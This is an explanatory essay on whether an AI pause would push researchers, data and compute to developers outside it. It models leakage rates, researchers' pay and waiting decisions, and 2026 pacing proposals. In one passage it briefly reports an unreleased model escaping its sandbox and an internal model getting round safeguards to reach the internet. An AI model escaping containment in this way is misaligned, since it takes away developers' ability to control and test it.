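# Would an AI pause push researchers and data work into organisations that do not take part?

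## What a pause would cover and who would be outside it

An AI pause is a halt to specified work on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It could be set by agreement or by law, for a fixed or an open-ended period. The idea became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The laboratories did not stop, but by late 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies were asking for slower progress, though seldom for a halt.

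Supporters of a pause want time to learn how to keep AI systems under control. A common reply is that the work would move elsewhere. Researchers would take jobs with companies or countries that kept going, data and code would move with them or before them, and less careful developers would produce the same models a little later. Displacement is this movement of people, data and code to non-participating organisations, which are companies, start-ups, state projects or covert groups, at home or abroad, that a given pause does not bind. How much these organisations could gain from displacement depends partly on which resources they lack.

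### The inputs to a frontier model

To make a frontier model, a developer needs researchers and engineers, computing power ("compute"), data and code. The researchers and engineers design the training methods and diagnose problems. Compute comes mostly from specialised chips in large data centres. The data include text, images and the practice tasks on which models learn to act. Code runs the training and the experiments that precede it. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model.

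Weights, code and datasets are files that someone with access can copy in hours or days, so a copy made before a pause would still be available during it. In November 2026, Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, put off training its next model and planned to use part of the delay to protect that model's weights better from theft, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). The company had already found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

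Researchers move more slowly than files because a new job takes weeks or months to arrange, and a job abroad may need a visa unless it is remote. Their skill is also harder to copy, since much of it is unwritten knowledge that they pass on by working together.

Compute is the slowest to move, since a large data centre needs land, power and many scarce chips. But a laboratory can rent chips in another country and train on them over a network. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked Washington to stop selling powerful AI chips to China and to act against smuggling and remote access to data centres elsewhere. How much a researcher's departure matters may depend on access to chips. Without them, a researcher cannot train a frontier model, but can still work on methods that need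 fewer chips.

### Who stops and who carries on

The same word, "pause", covers arrangements that leave very different groups outside.

| Who pauses | Who remains outside | Shortest move for a researcher |
|---|---|---|
| One company | Every rival at home and abroad, start-ups, state projects | A job with a rival in the same city |
| Several companies | Companies that did not join, new start-ups, foreign developers, state projects | A start-up or a company outside the deal, in the same country |
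| One country | All foreign companies and governments, and covert groups at home | A remote job for a foreign employer |
| The main powers together | Smaller states with data centres, covert groups, secret projects run by the parties themselves | A post in a third country, or in a secret project |

The first row has real cases. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused frontier training efforts in August 2026 and shifted resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test a model. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that OpenAI also delayed training of its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got round security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Anthropic followed with a six-week delay in November,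 which was not prompted by an incident. In each case, every other developer was free to continue. Amodei called Anthropic's six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That narrow gap is also a reason to expect pauses by single companies to stay short.

Companies have so far only talked about a joint pause. At a staff meeting in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, thought consensus might be hard to reach. Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official interviewed for the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, describes a kind of prisoner's dilemma in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without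 some assurance that the other will not take advantage. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and investors might punish a company that slowed down.

If the United States paused alone, the most important developers outside the pause would be Chinese. Castillo and Chan (2026) report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* that Chinese models are often cheaper to use than American ones and by some measures just as capable. A pause that bound both countries would formally cover those developers, and the main worries would then be cheating and countries that had not signed. Displacement therefore means something different in each row of the table. In the first row it means ordinary job changes, and in the last it would usually mean breaking the law or emigrating to a place with far fewer chips.

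### How long a pause lasts and which work it stops

A short pause lasts weeks or months, an extended pause lasts a year or more, and an open-ended pause lasts until some condition is met, such as developers being able to show that the next systems are safe. Few people would change employer over a two-week pause, but a pause with no end date makes careers uncertain and gives organisations outside it time to build what they lack.

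Cheaper hardware would also help organisations outside a pause. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher and a critic of pauses, pointed out in 2023 that most proposals did not restrict chip development, and that the computing power a given sum buys had doubled about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, the same budget buys about 15% more after six months, 2.3 times as much after three years and 16 times as much after ten. A covert or foreign laboratory that could not afford a frontier training run at the start of a long pause might be able to afford one before the end, even without help from a defector.

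Which work a pause stops matters as much as its timing. A company can hold back the release of a finished model, put off training the next one, keep a new model out of its own research, or stop the research. In 2026, Anthropic withheld new frontier models from general release until its filters against misuse improved. It also put off pre-training, the opening stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data, but no other stage of training, and its researchers kept working.

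A narrow halt may achieve little. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, uses the group's model to estimate the effects of three measures. The six-week delay in pre-training pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Keeping each new model out of AI research for 14 days delays the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four, if the company keeps this up throughout the period of rapid acceleration. A wait of 60 to 90 days, applied from January 2027 to every improvement in a model, lengthens those delays to about two months and three and a half to five months respectively. The ranges around these medians are wide, and all the estimates come from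 a single forecasting model. The ordering of the three measures is still plausible, since a company that halts one training run while its experiments continue gives up little, so its researchers have little reason to leave.

### The displacement claim

Belrose's argument of 2023 is a useful statement of the claim because she broke it into separate predictions. Displacement was one of three dangers she saw in a pause. The others were that safety researchers would be stuck with weaker models to study, and that progress would come in a sudden jump once the pause ended. On displacement, she expected the following if one or more Western countries paused:

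- Illegal laboratories would appear inside the pausing countries. They would train their models remotely, on hardware in countries that had not paused, to escape detection, and would presumably care less about safety than legal ones.
- The least safety-minded researchers would drain away to laboratories with headquarters abroad.
- Because of remote work, those researchers would not necessarily have to leave home.
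- Governments outside the pause would seize the chance to promote AI investment and research, hoping to leap ahead.

She added that progress abroad would limit how long the pause could last. As organisations outside the pause caught up, pressure to lift it would grow, and a government in a hurry would be less likely to lift it gradually.

These predictions assume, as Belrose states openly, that the pause is not international. She thought a worldwide agreement highly unlikely, because each country could gain enormous economic and military advantages by refusing to sign, or by signing and carrying on in secret. She thought it equally unlikely that every government could be persuaded that AI is as hard to control as pessimists believe, especially if powerful AI was only three to ten years away. She rejected the ban on chemical weapons as a precedent, since general AI would be far more useful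 than any chemical weapon. She also thought a worldwide pause would be undesirable even if it were possible, because the global institutions needed to enforce it would raise the risk of permanent tyranny.

A supporter of a treaty can therefore accept much of the list and draw the opposite lesson, that the main powers should pause together, but a supporter of a national pause has to argue about how many people would leave, what they could do on arrival, and how much more outside governments would spend. Belrose did not estimate any of these. Her predictions rest on incentives and on how governments generally behave. They need to be tested separately, because a country could stop remote work for foreign laboratories and still be unable to stop a foreign government from spending more.

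### Where the proposals stand in December 2026

In 2026, companies and governments have mostly discussed pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in capability without halting training. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published a statement on pacing, which both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). By September the statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had 1,386 signatories, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

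The letter *Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to support international work on the technical and political tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Its stated reason is that every company and country is under heavy competitive pressure not to slow down alone, which is directly relevant to displacement. Ilya Sutskever, who heads the start-up Safe Superintelligence, added in a personal comment that the effort works only if it is international and that a bad implementation could make things worse. The letter is decent evidence that many of the people who would have to stop work see a case for being able to stop. It is much weaker evidence about who would leave during an actual halt, because nobody lost a job or a project by signing it.

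*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, proposes three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators lasting access, much like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult. The third step is to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as their compliance can be verified. Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress.

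The four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Governments were less receptive. Castillo and Chan reported that President Trump played down federal action the next day, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". China's foreign ministry responded to the essay's call for chip restrictions by complaining about fearmongering and confrontation. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists Trump's resistance, competition and the pursuit of profit among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown.

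On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page text provides for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and company board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed it up as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, noted that the accord is voluntary. It does not slow anyone down. No Chinese company signed it, and neither did Microsoft, Safe Superintelligence or Thinking Machines, another start-up whose chief scientist signed the staff letter.

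*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, called for a federal law with mandatory risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Under the speed limit, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a markedly better model to develop its successors. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and began moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to safety and security, on top of dozens it had already moved. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called it imperative to keep building smarter AI and proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A day earlier, Google DeepMind had attributed the latest advance in its Gemini models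 to self-improvement.

Leaders of Google DeepMind and Microsoft joined the calls for limits at the start of December, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarises Axios reporting. The White House adviser David Sacks dismissed Amodei's plan as regulatory capture, meaning rules that favour the companies that asked for them, and no new law had followed. Anthropic and OpenAI now share data on how fast their models are improving, but Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026) reported on 8 December that they disagree on how to measure this and on when to slow down. The United States and China have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which would be a much smaller commitment than a shared limit.

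No country has paused, and the companies' delays have been partial and mostly brief, so they provide little evidence about displacement under a real halt. In his November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would have it resume only if the talks fail and China seems determined to continue, and then only as fast as the race requires.

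Much of this disagreement is about how much time safety work needs. Lifland thinks it needs many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and concludes that a domestic slowdown cannot be enough. Amodei thinks that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher than Lifland about Anthropic's safety standards but agrees with Amodei on China. In Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he accepts that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back.

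### The leakage rate

A lead over outsiders can shrink for two reasons, and arguments about pauses often run them together. Outsiders may simply go on as before while the leaders stand still. Or they may speed up because of the pause, with the help of people, data and copies that would otherwise have stayed where they were, or of money that a government would otherwise not have spent. The leakage rate measures only the second effect:

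*leakage rate = extra progress made outside because of the pause ÷ progress given up inside*

Climate economists use a similar ratio for factories that move abroad to escape a carbon tax. Suppose that the companies inside a pause would have made 80 units of progress during that period without it, but instead make none. Outsiders would have made 30 units without the pause but make 42 with it. The extra 12 units divided by the 80 lost gives a leakage rate of 15%, and total progress is 68 units lower than it would have been. At a rate of 100% the pause would have no effect on total progress, and above that it would speed AI up.

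The leakage rate can also be negative. Outsiders learn from the leaders' published methods and train their own models on the outputs of stronger ones, and a pause would deprive them of new material. Belrose herself assumed that AI in non-pausing countries would improve "at a steady but somewhat reduced pace", which would fit a modest leakage rate or even a negative one. She still expected harm, partly because a unit of progress may be more dangerous in a careless laboratory than in a careful one, a difference the leakage rate does not measure.

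The leaders could also lose their lead even at a low rate. If the paused companies in the example began 36 units ahead, outsiders working at their old speed would finish the pause 6 units behind, but with the 12 extra units they would finish 6 units ahead.

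## Why a researcher would leave or stay during a pause

Some of the extra progress outside a pause would come from people who change employers. Suppose a company stops training frontier models, and an organisation outside the pause offers a job to one of the researchers who trained them. Her decision would depend on pay, the work she would do if she stayed, her standing among colleagues, her view of the danger from AI and her life outside the company.

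### Pay, work and standing

*Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a post on an AI safety forum, examines whether researchers would leave or stay during a pause at companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. It considers conditional pauses, in which a company stops because certain danger signs have appeared. The author says they don't know how these companies govern themselves, and assumes that the companies have almost no plans for a pause.

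According to the post, a pause most affects the people who advance capabilities. They tend to have the highest status in the company and longer track records than product staff, most of whom are recent hires, so they can rally their colleagues against the decision. They also have skills and inside knowledge that would speed up a rival. A company that expects to lose them has a strong reason never to pause, and one that pauses anyway will keep losing staff to companies that do not. The post adds that each departure increases the risk to everyone else, because it brings another laboratory closer to the capability level at which it too should pause, and any laboratory might fail to do so.

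Much of a researcher's pay comes in company shares, and one reply to the post urges companies to pay mainly in money that would keep its value if capabilities work ended. Shares vest, meaning they become the employee's own after a period of service. A researcher keeps her vested shares whether she stays or goes, so a fall in their price makes her poorer without giving her a reason to leave. Only the unvested shares, which she forfeits by leaving, give her a reason to stay, and that reason weakens when the price falls. If she is due $4 million in shares over the next two years and a pause halves their price, leaving costs her $2 million less than before.

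It is hard to say how far the share price would fall. A company that paused alone might lose customers to rivals with newer models. If all the leading companies paused together, none would lose customers this way and all would save money on training, but investors who had paid for rapid growth might still sell. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* (2026) notes that Anthropic's planned share listing could let employees sell shares they have earned. A researcher who had already sold would have less to lose from a pause and could better afford to turn down a higher salary elsewhere.

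Idleness may bother some researchers more than losing money. According to the post, a sudden pause would leave some people with little to do, and the company might dismiss them. A commenter suggested giving every employee a "pause role", a project or team to join if a pause began, but doubted that a large company could redirect much of its workforce within days or weeks. Some firms did so at the start of the Covid pandemic, when the alternative was to lose much of their profit. Another commenter thought the problem was smaller, because software companies reorganise routinely and often move people between very different teams. This commenter argued that staff who keep servers running or collect and clean data largely do not care what the servers or data are used for. Relatively few researchers would need new projects, on this view, and the good ones probably have ideas about safety that they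 have not got round to pursuing.

That reply is persuasive about support staff, who make up much of a large company, but less so about researchers, the people a rival most wants to hire. Someone who has spent years making models more capable may have neither the skill nor the wish to study their safety. A further comment pointed out that a laboratory that already gives a large fraction of its people and resources to safety could gradually absorb the rest into that work, but one with a tiny safety team could not. Anthropic reassigned staff to safety and security in November, though on a modest scale and while its capabilities research continued.

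How many people need new work also depends on what the rules forbid. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose limiting the computing power that companies use to improve capabilities, while leaving room for safety research and some product development. They treat work that needs little computing power as negligible, so a researcher could carry on with theory or small experiments. But they would rather restrict some harmless work than let harmful work through, so the rules may restrict a researcher's project even if it is harmless. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example in which capabilities research falls from 66% of a company's computing power to 20%, while 51% goes to serving customers. If every capabilities researcher stayed in that work, each would have about 30% of her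 former computing power. If seven in ten moved to other work, the rest would each have about as much as before. A full halt would leave no computing power for capabilities research, and outside offers would be more attractive.

Ambition is another reason to leave. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) interviewed early signatories of the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter. One, the former technology executive Alessandro Perilli, described a "once-in-a-lifetime chance" to be the person who delivers AGI, and doubted that people who saw it that way would let ethicists stop them. Curiosity is a related motive, but it is a reason to leave only if the outside organisation has the necessary chips. A researcher who leaves a company with huge data centres for one with a small cluster may end up further from the frontier than colleagues who stayed to study existing models.

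Loyalty can lead a researcher to stay or to leave, because people are often more attached to their colleagues or to a leader than to the company. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, about 700 of some 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft. The board took him back within days, before they had to carry out the threat. The incentives post treats this revolt as a guide to the backlash that a sudden pause might cause. The comparison is loose, since the signatories wanted to keep working together under the same leader, and a leader who announced a pause might keep that loyalty. The episode does suggest that researchers would leave in groups, because a job elsewhere is more attractive when the rest of the team is going too.

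Family ties mostly discourage long-distance moves. A job abroad usually disrupts a partner's career and a child's schooling, but a job with a rival across town need not. A foreign employee may face a visa deadline even when changing jobs locally.

### Uncertain length and the value of waiting

A simple model, with figures invented for illustration, shows how these considerations combine with the length of the pause. Suppose moving imposes a one-time loss *m* on the researcher, which includes forfeited shares, the trouble of relocating and anything else she gives up. In return she gains *g* a year until the pause ends, including whatever value she puts on more interesting work. The pause ends with probability *λ* a year, so its expected length is 1/*λ* years. She discounts future gains at a rate *r*, because a dollar next year is worth less to her than a dollar today.

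A gain that lies *t* years ahead counts for less because of the discount, and for less again because the pause may be over by then. Together these shrink it by a factor of *e*^(−(*r* + *λ*)*t*). Adding up all the future gains gives *g*/(*r* + *λ*), and the move pays if

*g* / (*r* + *λ*) > *m*

With *g* at $1 million, *m* at $2 million and *r* at 5%, the results are as follows.

| Expected length of the pause | Present value of the gain | Result after the $2m cost |
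|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $0.49m | −$1.51m |
| 1 year | $0.95m | −$1.05m |
| 2 years | $1.82m | −$0.18m |
| 3 years | $2.61m | +$0.61m |
| 5 years | $4.00m | +$2.00m |
| No end expected | $20.00m | +$18.00m |

The break-even length is *m*/(*g* − *rm*), or about 2.2 years. A $1 million move is worthwhile if the expected pause is longer than about a year, and a $4 million move if it is longer than five years. Avoiding Anthropic's six-week delay in November would have been worth a little over $100,000 to such a researcher, far less than the cost of moving. Even if nobody left because of the delay, we would learn very little from that about a pause of several years.

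The model assumes that the gain from moving ends when the pause does. Moving would become worthwhile sooner if the researcher kept her higher salary afterwards, but later or never if her old company resumed work without her and overtook her new one. The model also assumes, unrealistically, that she learns nothing about the length of the pause as it goes on. Correcting this would make staying more attractive.

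Suppose she thinks the pause is equally likely to be short, with an expected length of six months, or long, with an expected length of five years, and she expects to learn which in six months. Moving today is worth $0.24 million on average after costs, so by the simple rule she should go. But waiting lets her move only if the pause turns out to be long. Even after allowing for the half-year of lost gains and the chance that a long pause ends early, waiting is worth $0.88 million, because she avoids a $2 million mistake if the pause is short. Economists call this advantage the option value of waiting, and it arises whenever a decision is costly to reverse and better information is coming.

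Waiting is only this attractive if the job offer stays open. An outside organisation that understood this would set a deadline or keep its best posts for the people who came first. If colleagues begin to leave, the researcher may also worry that others will fill the good posts first.

A government could announce one long pause or a short one that it renews when necessary. In the same illustration, if the pause is fixed at five years, moving immediately is worth $2.4 million to the researcher after costs. If the government instead announces a six-month pause that it may renew, she would lose about $1.5 million by moving if there were no renewal. She moves only if she thinks each renewal is more than about 77% likely, which again corresponds to an expected pause of about 2.2 years.

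The difference is that she approaches that belief gradually, with each renewal. If she judged only by the record, she might put the chance of another renewal at one-half before the first, two-thirds after it, three-quarters after the second and four-fifths after the third. She would pass the threshold eighteen months into the pause. Short pauses therefore tend to delay departures, and may prevent them if the pause does end soon, but they cannot keep people indefinitely once renewal has become routine.

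Short, renewable pauses also have drawbacks. Each deadline gives opponents an occasion to lobby against renewal, and a researcher who may be back at her old work in six months has little reason to learn a new field. A long pause gives companies time to plan the reassignments recommended in the incentives post, but it also gives outside recruiters a reason to build an organisation for people to join.

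### Whether the least cautious would leave

Belrose predicted that a national pause would lead the least safety-minded researchers to move to laboratories abroad. The model gives this some support. A researcher who thinks that frontier work is dangerous values it less, so her *g* is lower, and if *g* is negative, no pause is long enough to make her move. Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated doesn't value the work less for this reason, and may also resent the pause.

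Whether researchers leave also depends on personal circumstances that have little to do with caution. A 25-year-old with no children and few unvested shares can move easily whatever he thinks about the danger, while someone who doubts the danger may stay because of a mortgage and a large grant of shares. The people who left would probably be less cautious than those who stayed, but they would also be younger, have fewer ties or be moving closer to home.

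Even if researchers who are unworried about AI are much more likely to leave, both the leavers and the stayers will be mixed groups. Suppose, again purely as an illustration, that 300 of a company's 1,000 researchers are unworried and 700 are worried, and that 10% of the unworried and 3% of the worried leave. The company loses 30 unworried researchers and 21 worried ones. The unworried make up 30% of the original staff and 59% of the leavers, so Belrose would be right about the direction. But about two in five leavers would still be worried about AI, and the unworried share of the remaining staff would fall only to 28%.

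Fear of AI can also lead researchers to join organisations that do not pause. A commenter on the incentives post recalled that tens of thousands of people worked eagerly on nuclear weapons during the Cold War, although they knew the weapons might destroy at least their own country. A researcher who fears AI may fear a rival's AI more, and may conclude that a laboratory that carries on needs careful people. The selection claim therefore depends both on how worried cautious researchers are and on what they think a pause would achieve.

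Researchers' opinions are better documented than their moves between employers. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, 73% were substantially or extremely concerned about AI-enabled bioweapons, and 79% about the manipulation of public opinion. Yet respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, so concern about AI does not reliably show even that a researcher supports slowing down. Most respondents also worked outside the few companies that a pause would bind.

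On 28 July 2026, the signatories of the staff letter *Pacing the Frontier* included 533 people at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* puts Anthropic's workforce at roughly 5,000 in June, which would mean that about 11% signed on the day the letter was published. This rough figure does not measure opinion among researchers, because recruiters and sales staff also signed. But the signatories include OpenAI's lead for pre-training systems and its technical lead for pre-training data, whose work a halt would stop directly, so caution evidently extends beyond the safety teams.

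The other 89% did not necessarily oppose the statement. Some may never have considered signing, and others may have disliked the wording or wanted something stronger. Most of those who signed did so early. The list had 1,324 names by 2 August, when the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it, about 60 fewer than in September. Although Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the statement, 267 of the first day's signatories chose to be anonymous.

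Even sincere signatories may not expect or want the exact measures in a letter. Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 early signatories of the 2023 letter, heard from 37 and spoke to 21 of them. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and the computer scientist Moshe Vardi disagreed with almost every line. Most wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. The sample is small, and a researcher at a frontier company in 2026 has more at stake than a professor did in 2023, but the interviews are a good reason not to treat either letter as a list of people who would stay in their jobs during a halt. A proper test of Belrose's claim would need data linking people's views on AI to their willingness to take a job at an organisation outside the pause, and neither the letters nor the AI Impacts survey provides it.

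Who leaves also matters less if outside organisations can train their own people. According to one reply to the incentives post, talent is scarce mainly because no more than a few thousand people have ever been able to experiment on large clusters of AI chips. If paused companies keep those people from working elsewhere, the shortage lasts only until tens of thousands of newcomers have learned the work. That seems right for a pause of many years. In a shorter one, newcomers would still need access to large clusters and somebody to learn from, so an experienced defector could be valuable as a teacher.

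### Leaving because there is no pause

Without a pause, the researchers who leave are often the cautious ones. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation on 8 September 2026 and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that he had spent three years doing research at the two companies. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but expected the pressure to race to lead to corner-cutting. He also said that what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped to justify pressing on.

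Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and its shares begin to vest after six, so he gave up all his Anthropic equity. That makes his departure stronger evidence of conviction than a signature, although he still holds shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. Other researchers, particularly at Google, have also resigned over safety, but as Mills points out, they did so after years of work, when their shares had presumably vested.

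Colleagues who shared his worries stayed. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads work on alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger and Coxon had both signed the July letter. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reports that, hours before Coxon resigned, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast. A person can hold such views and still believe that he does more good inside the company, or want to keep his job.

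If cautious people have been resigning like this for years when a pause begins, the remaining staff will be less inclined to accept it, and more of them may take outside offers. An early or credible commitment to slow down could instead keep people like Coxon. Cautious people who leave do not always slow AI down. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a company that presented itself as the more safety-minded of the two, and by 2026 it was one of the leading AI developers.

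A researcher who resigns alone gives up a great deal and barely slows AI development. Companies have the same trouble slowing down alone, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported. Under a May 2026 proposal, researchers would pledge to step away from capabilities work for a set number of months, but only if enough of their peers at the frontier companies made the same pledge. The proposal's tentative list of companies was OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek. People could keep the pledge by taking leave, walking out, or continuing to work but only on safety.

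The proposer took the idea partly from synthetic biologists who had voluntarily stopped work towards mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules. Under the plan, a survey would first ask researchers what they might accept. A website would then publish the number of pledges at each company, without naming the company, so that people could see how close the threshold was. The plan faces serious obstacles. Organisers would have to confirm that pledgers really worked at the companies without exposing them to their employers, and people who walked out could lose their jobs or, if they were foreigners, their visas. Researchers in China might face consequences beyond dismissal. The proposer could not lead the effort and offered it to anyone who would, so in May nobody had yet pledged.

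One response to the proposal was that researchers may be losing the power to slow a company by walking out, because progress depends more and more on resources and less on the people who use them. By the same reasoning, a researcher who defected during a pause would speed up her new employer less than she would today, unless she brought something that its chips and models could not supply.

Companies still need their researchers for now. A running total of pledges to stop work would be better evidence of what researchers would do than any open letter, because everyone who pledged would have accepted a real risk of losing pay or a job. But the total would measure their willingness to stop work alongside many others, not their willingness to refuse a rival's offer when their own company has stopped and the rival has not.

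## Moving to another company in the same country

If only one company pauses, the easiest way for its researchers to leave may be to join another company nearby. OpenAI and Anthropic both have headquarters in San Francisco, and Google and Meta are less than an hour to the south. Citizens can move between them without a visa, while foreigners on the usual skilled-worker visa need the new employer to file a petition. These companies also have plenty of chips, which many employers abroad lack.

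Rival companies often rent those chips from the same suppliers. Tarre (2026) reported in *Mirendil taps Google Cloud AI hypercomputer for research* that Mirendil, a start-up building frontier models, would train on Google's and Nvidia's chips through Google Cloud, and that the deal let it secure capacity quickly. Google Cloud also supplies Anthropic. If a large customer paused and gave up some of its rented chips, a supplier could offer them to a company that was still training. This would take time because big contracts often run for years. But a pause by one company could eventually free chips and people for its competitors.

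### Pay offers and departures in groups

Companies were paying very large sums for frontier researchers well before the slowdown proposals of 2026. In mid-2025 Meta, whose models had fallen behind, set up a superintelligence laboratory and recruited from OpenAI, Google, Apple and others. In June 2025 Sam Altman said Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down about $125 million over four years and then accepted about $250 million. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that the most sought-after researchers also get favourable vesting schedules, which weaken one of the main financial reasons to stay.

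Many people still turned Meta down. In July 2025 Wired reported that Meta had approached more than a dozen of the roughly 50 employees of Thinking Machines, the start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, and that nobody had accepted. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, did join Meta that October. Two researchers who had left OpenAI for Meta's new laboratory returned to OpenAI within weeks. These refusals should reassure supporters of a pause only a little, because the people who refused could keep doing frontier work where they were.

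Google lost several senior researchers in the summer of 2026. *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (Southern, 2026) reported that Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI in the same week of June that John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. Two more Gemini researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, were also leaving for Anthropic, according to *Дослідники штучного інтелекту продовжують залишати Google* (Сизов, 2026). Google had paid $2.7 billion in 2024 in a deal for Shazeer's start-up, Character.AI, partly to bring him back, but he stayed for less than two years. OpenAI and Anthropic could attract recruits with shares ahead of their stock-market listings.

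Some researchers move in groups. Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection in March 2024, in a deal reportedly worth about $650 million. In January 2026, two co-founders of Thinking Machines, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI with a colleague. A group is more useful to a rival than the same number of strangers, because its members work well together and each knows parts of a method that the others do not.

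None of these people left because of a pause, so an estimate of displacement has to subtract the moves that would have happened anyway. It also has to include people who would have joined the paused company but stayed at its rivals. Suppose that in a normal year 100 researchers leave a company for its rivals and 100 arrive from them, but during a pause 150 leave and 20 arrive. The rivals then have 130 more researchers than they would have had: 50 from extra departures and 80 who would otherwise have joined the paused company.

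### New laboratories

Researchers can also start their own company. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left to found Discovery Loop with three other Google veterans: Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals (another former co-leader of Gemini). The company builds AI agents that run experiments and learn from them, beginning with machine learning research, which many proposed pauses would restrict. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research* that the company received thousands of job applications within a day of its launch and had 43 staff by December.

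Other start-ups by well-known researchers have raised money about as fast. AMI Labs, which the former Meta scientist Yann LeCun founded in Paris, raised $1.03 billion four months after it began. The American examples below show that getting frontier-scale computing power usually takes longer.

| Laboratory and launch date | Where the founders came from | First very large sum | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
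| xAI, July 2023 | Google DeepMind, OpenAI and others | $6 billion after ten months | Its own centre with 100,000 chips after just over a year |
| Safe Superintelligence, June 2024 | Mainly OpenAI | $1 billion after three months | A deal for Google's chips, announced after ten months |
| Thinking Machines, February 2025 | Mainly OpenAI | $2 billion after five months | A very large supply of Nvidia chips, due from early 2027 |
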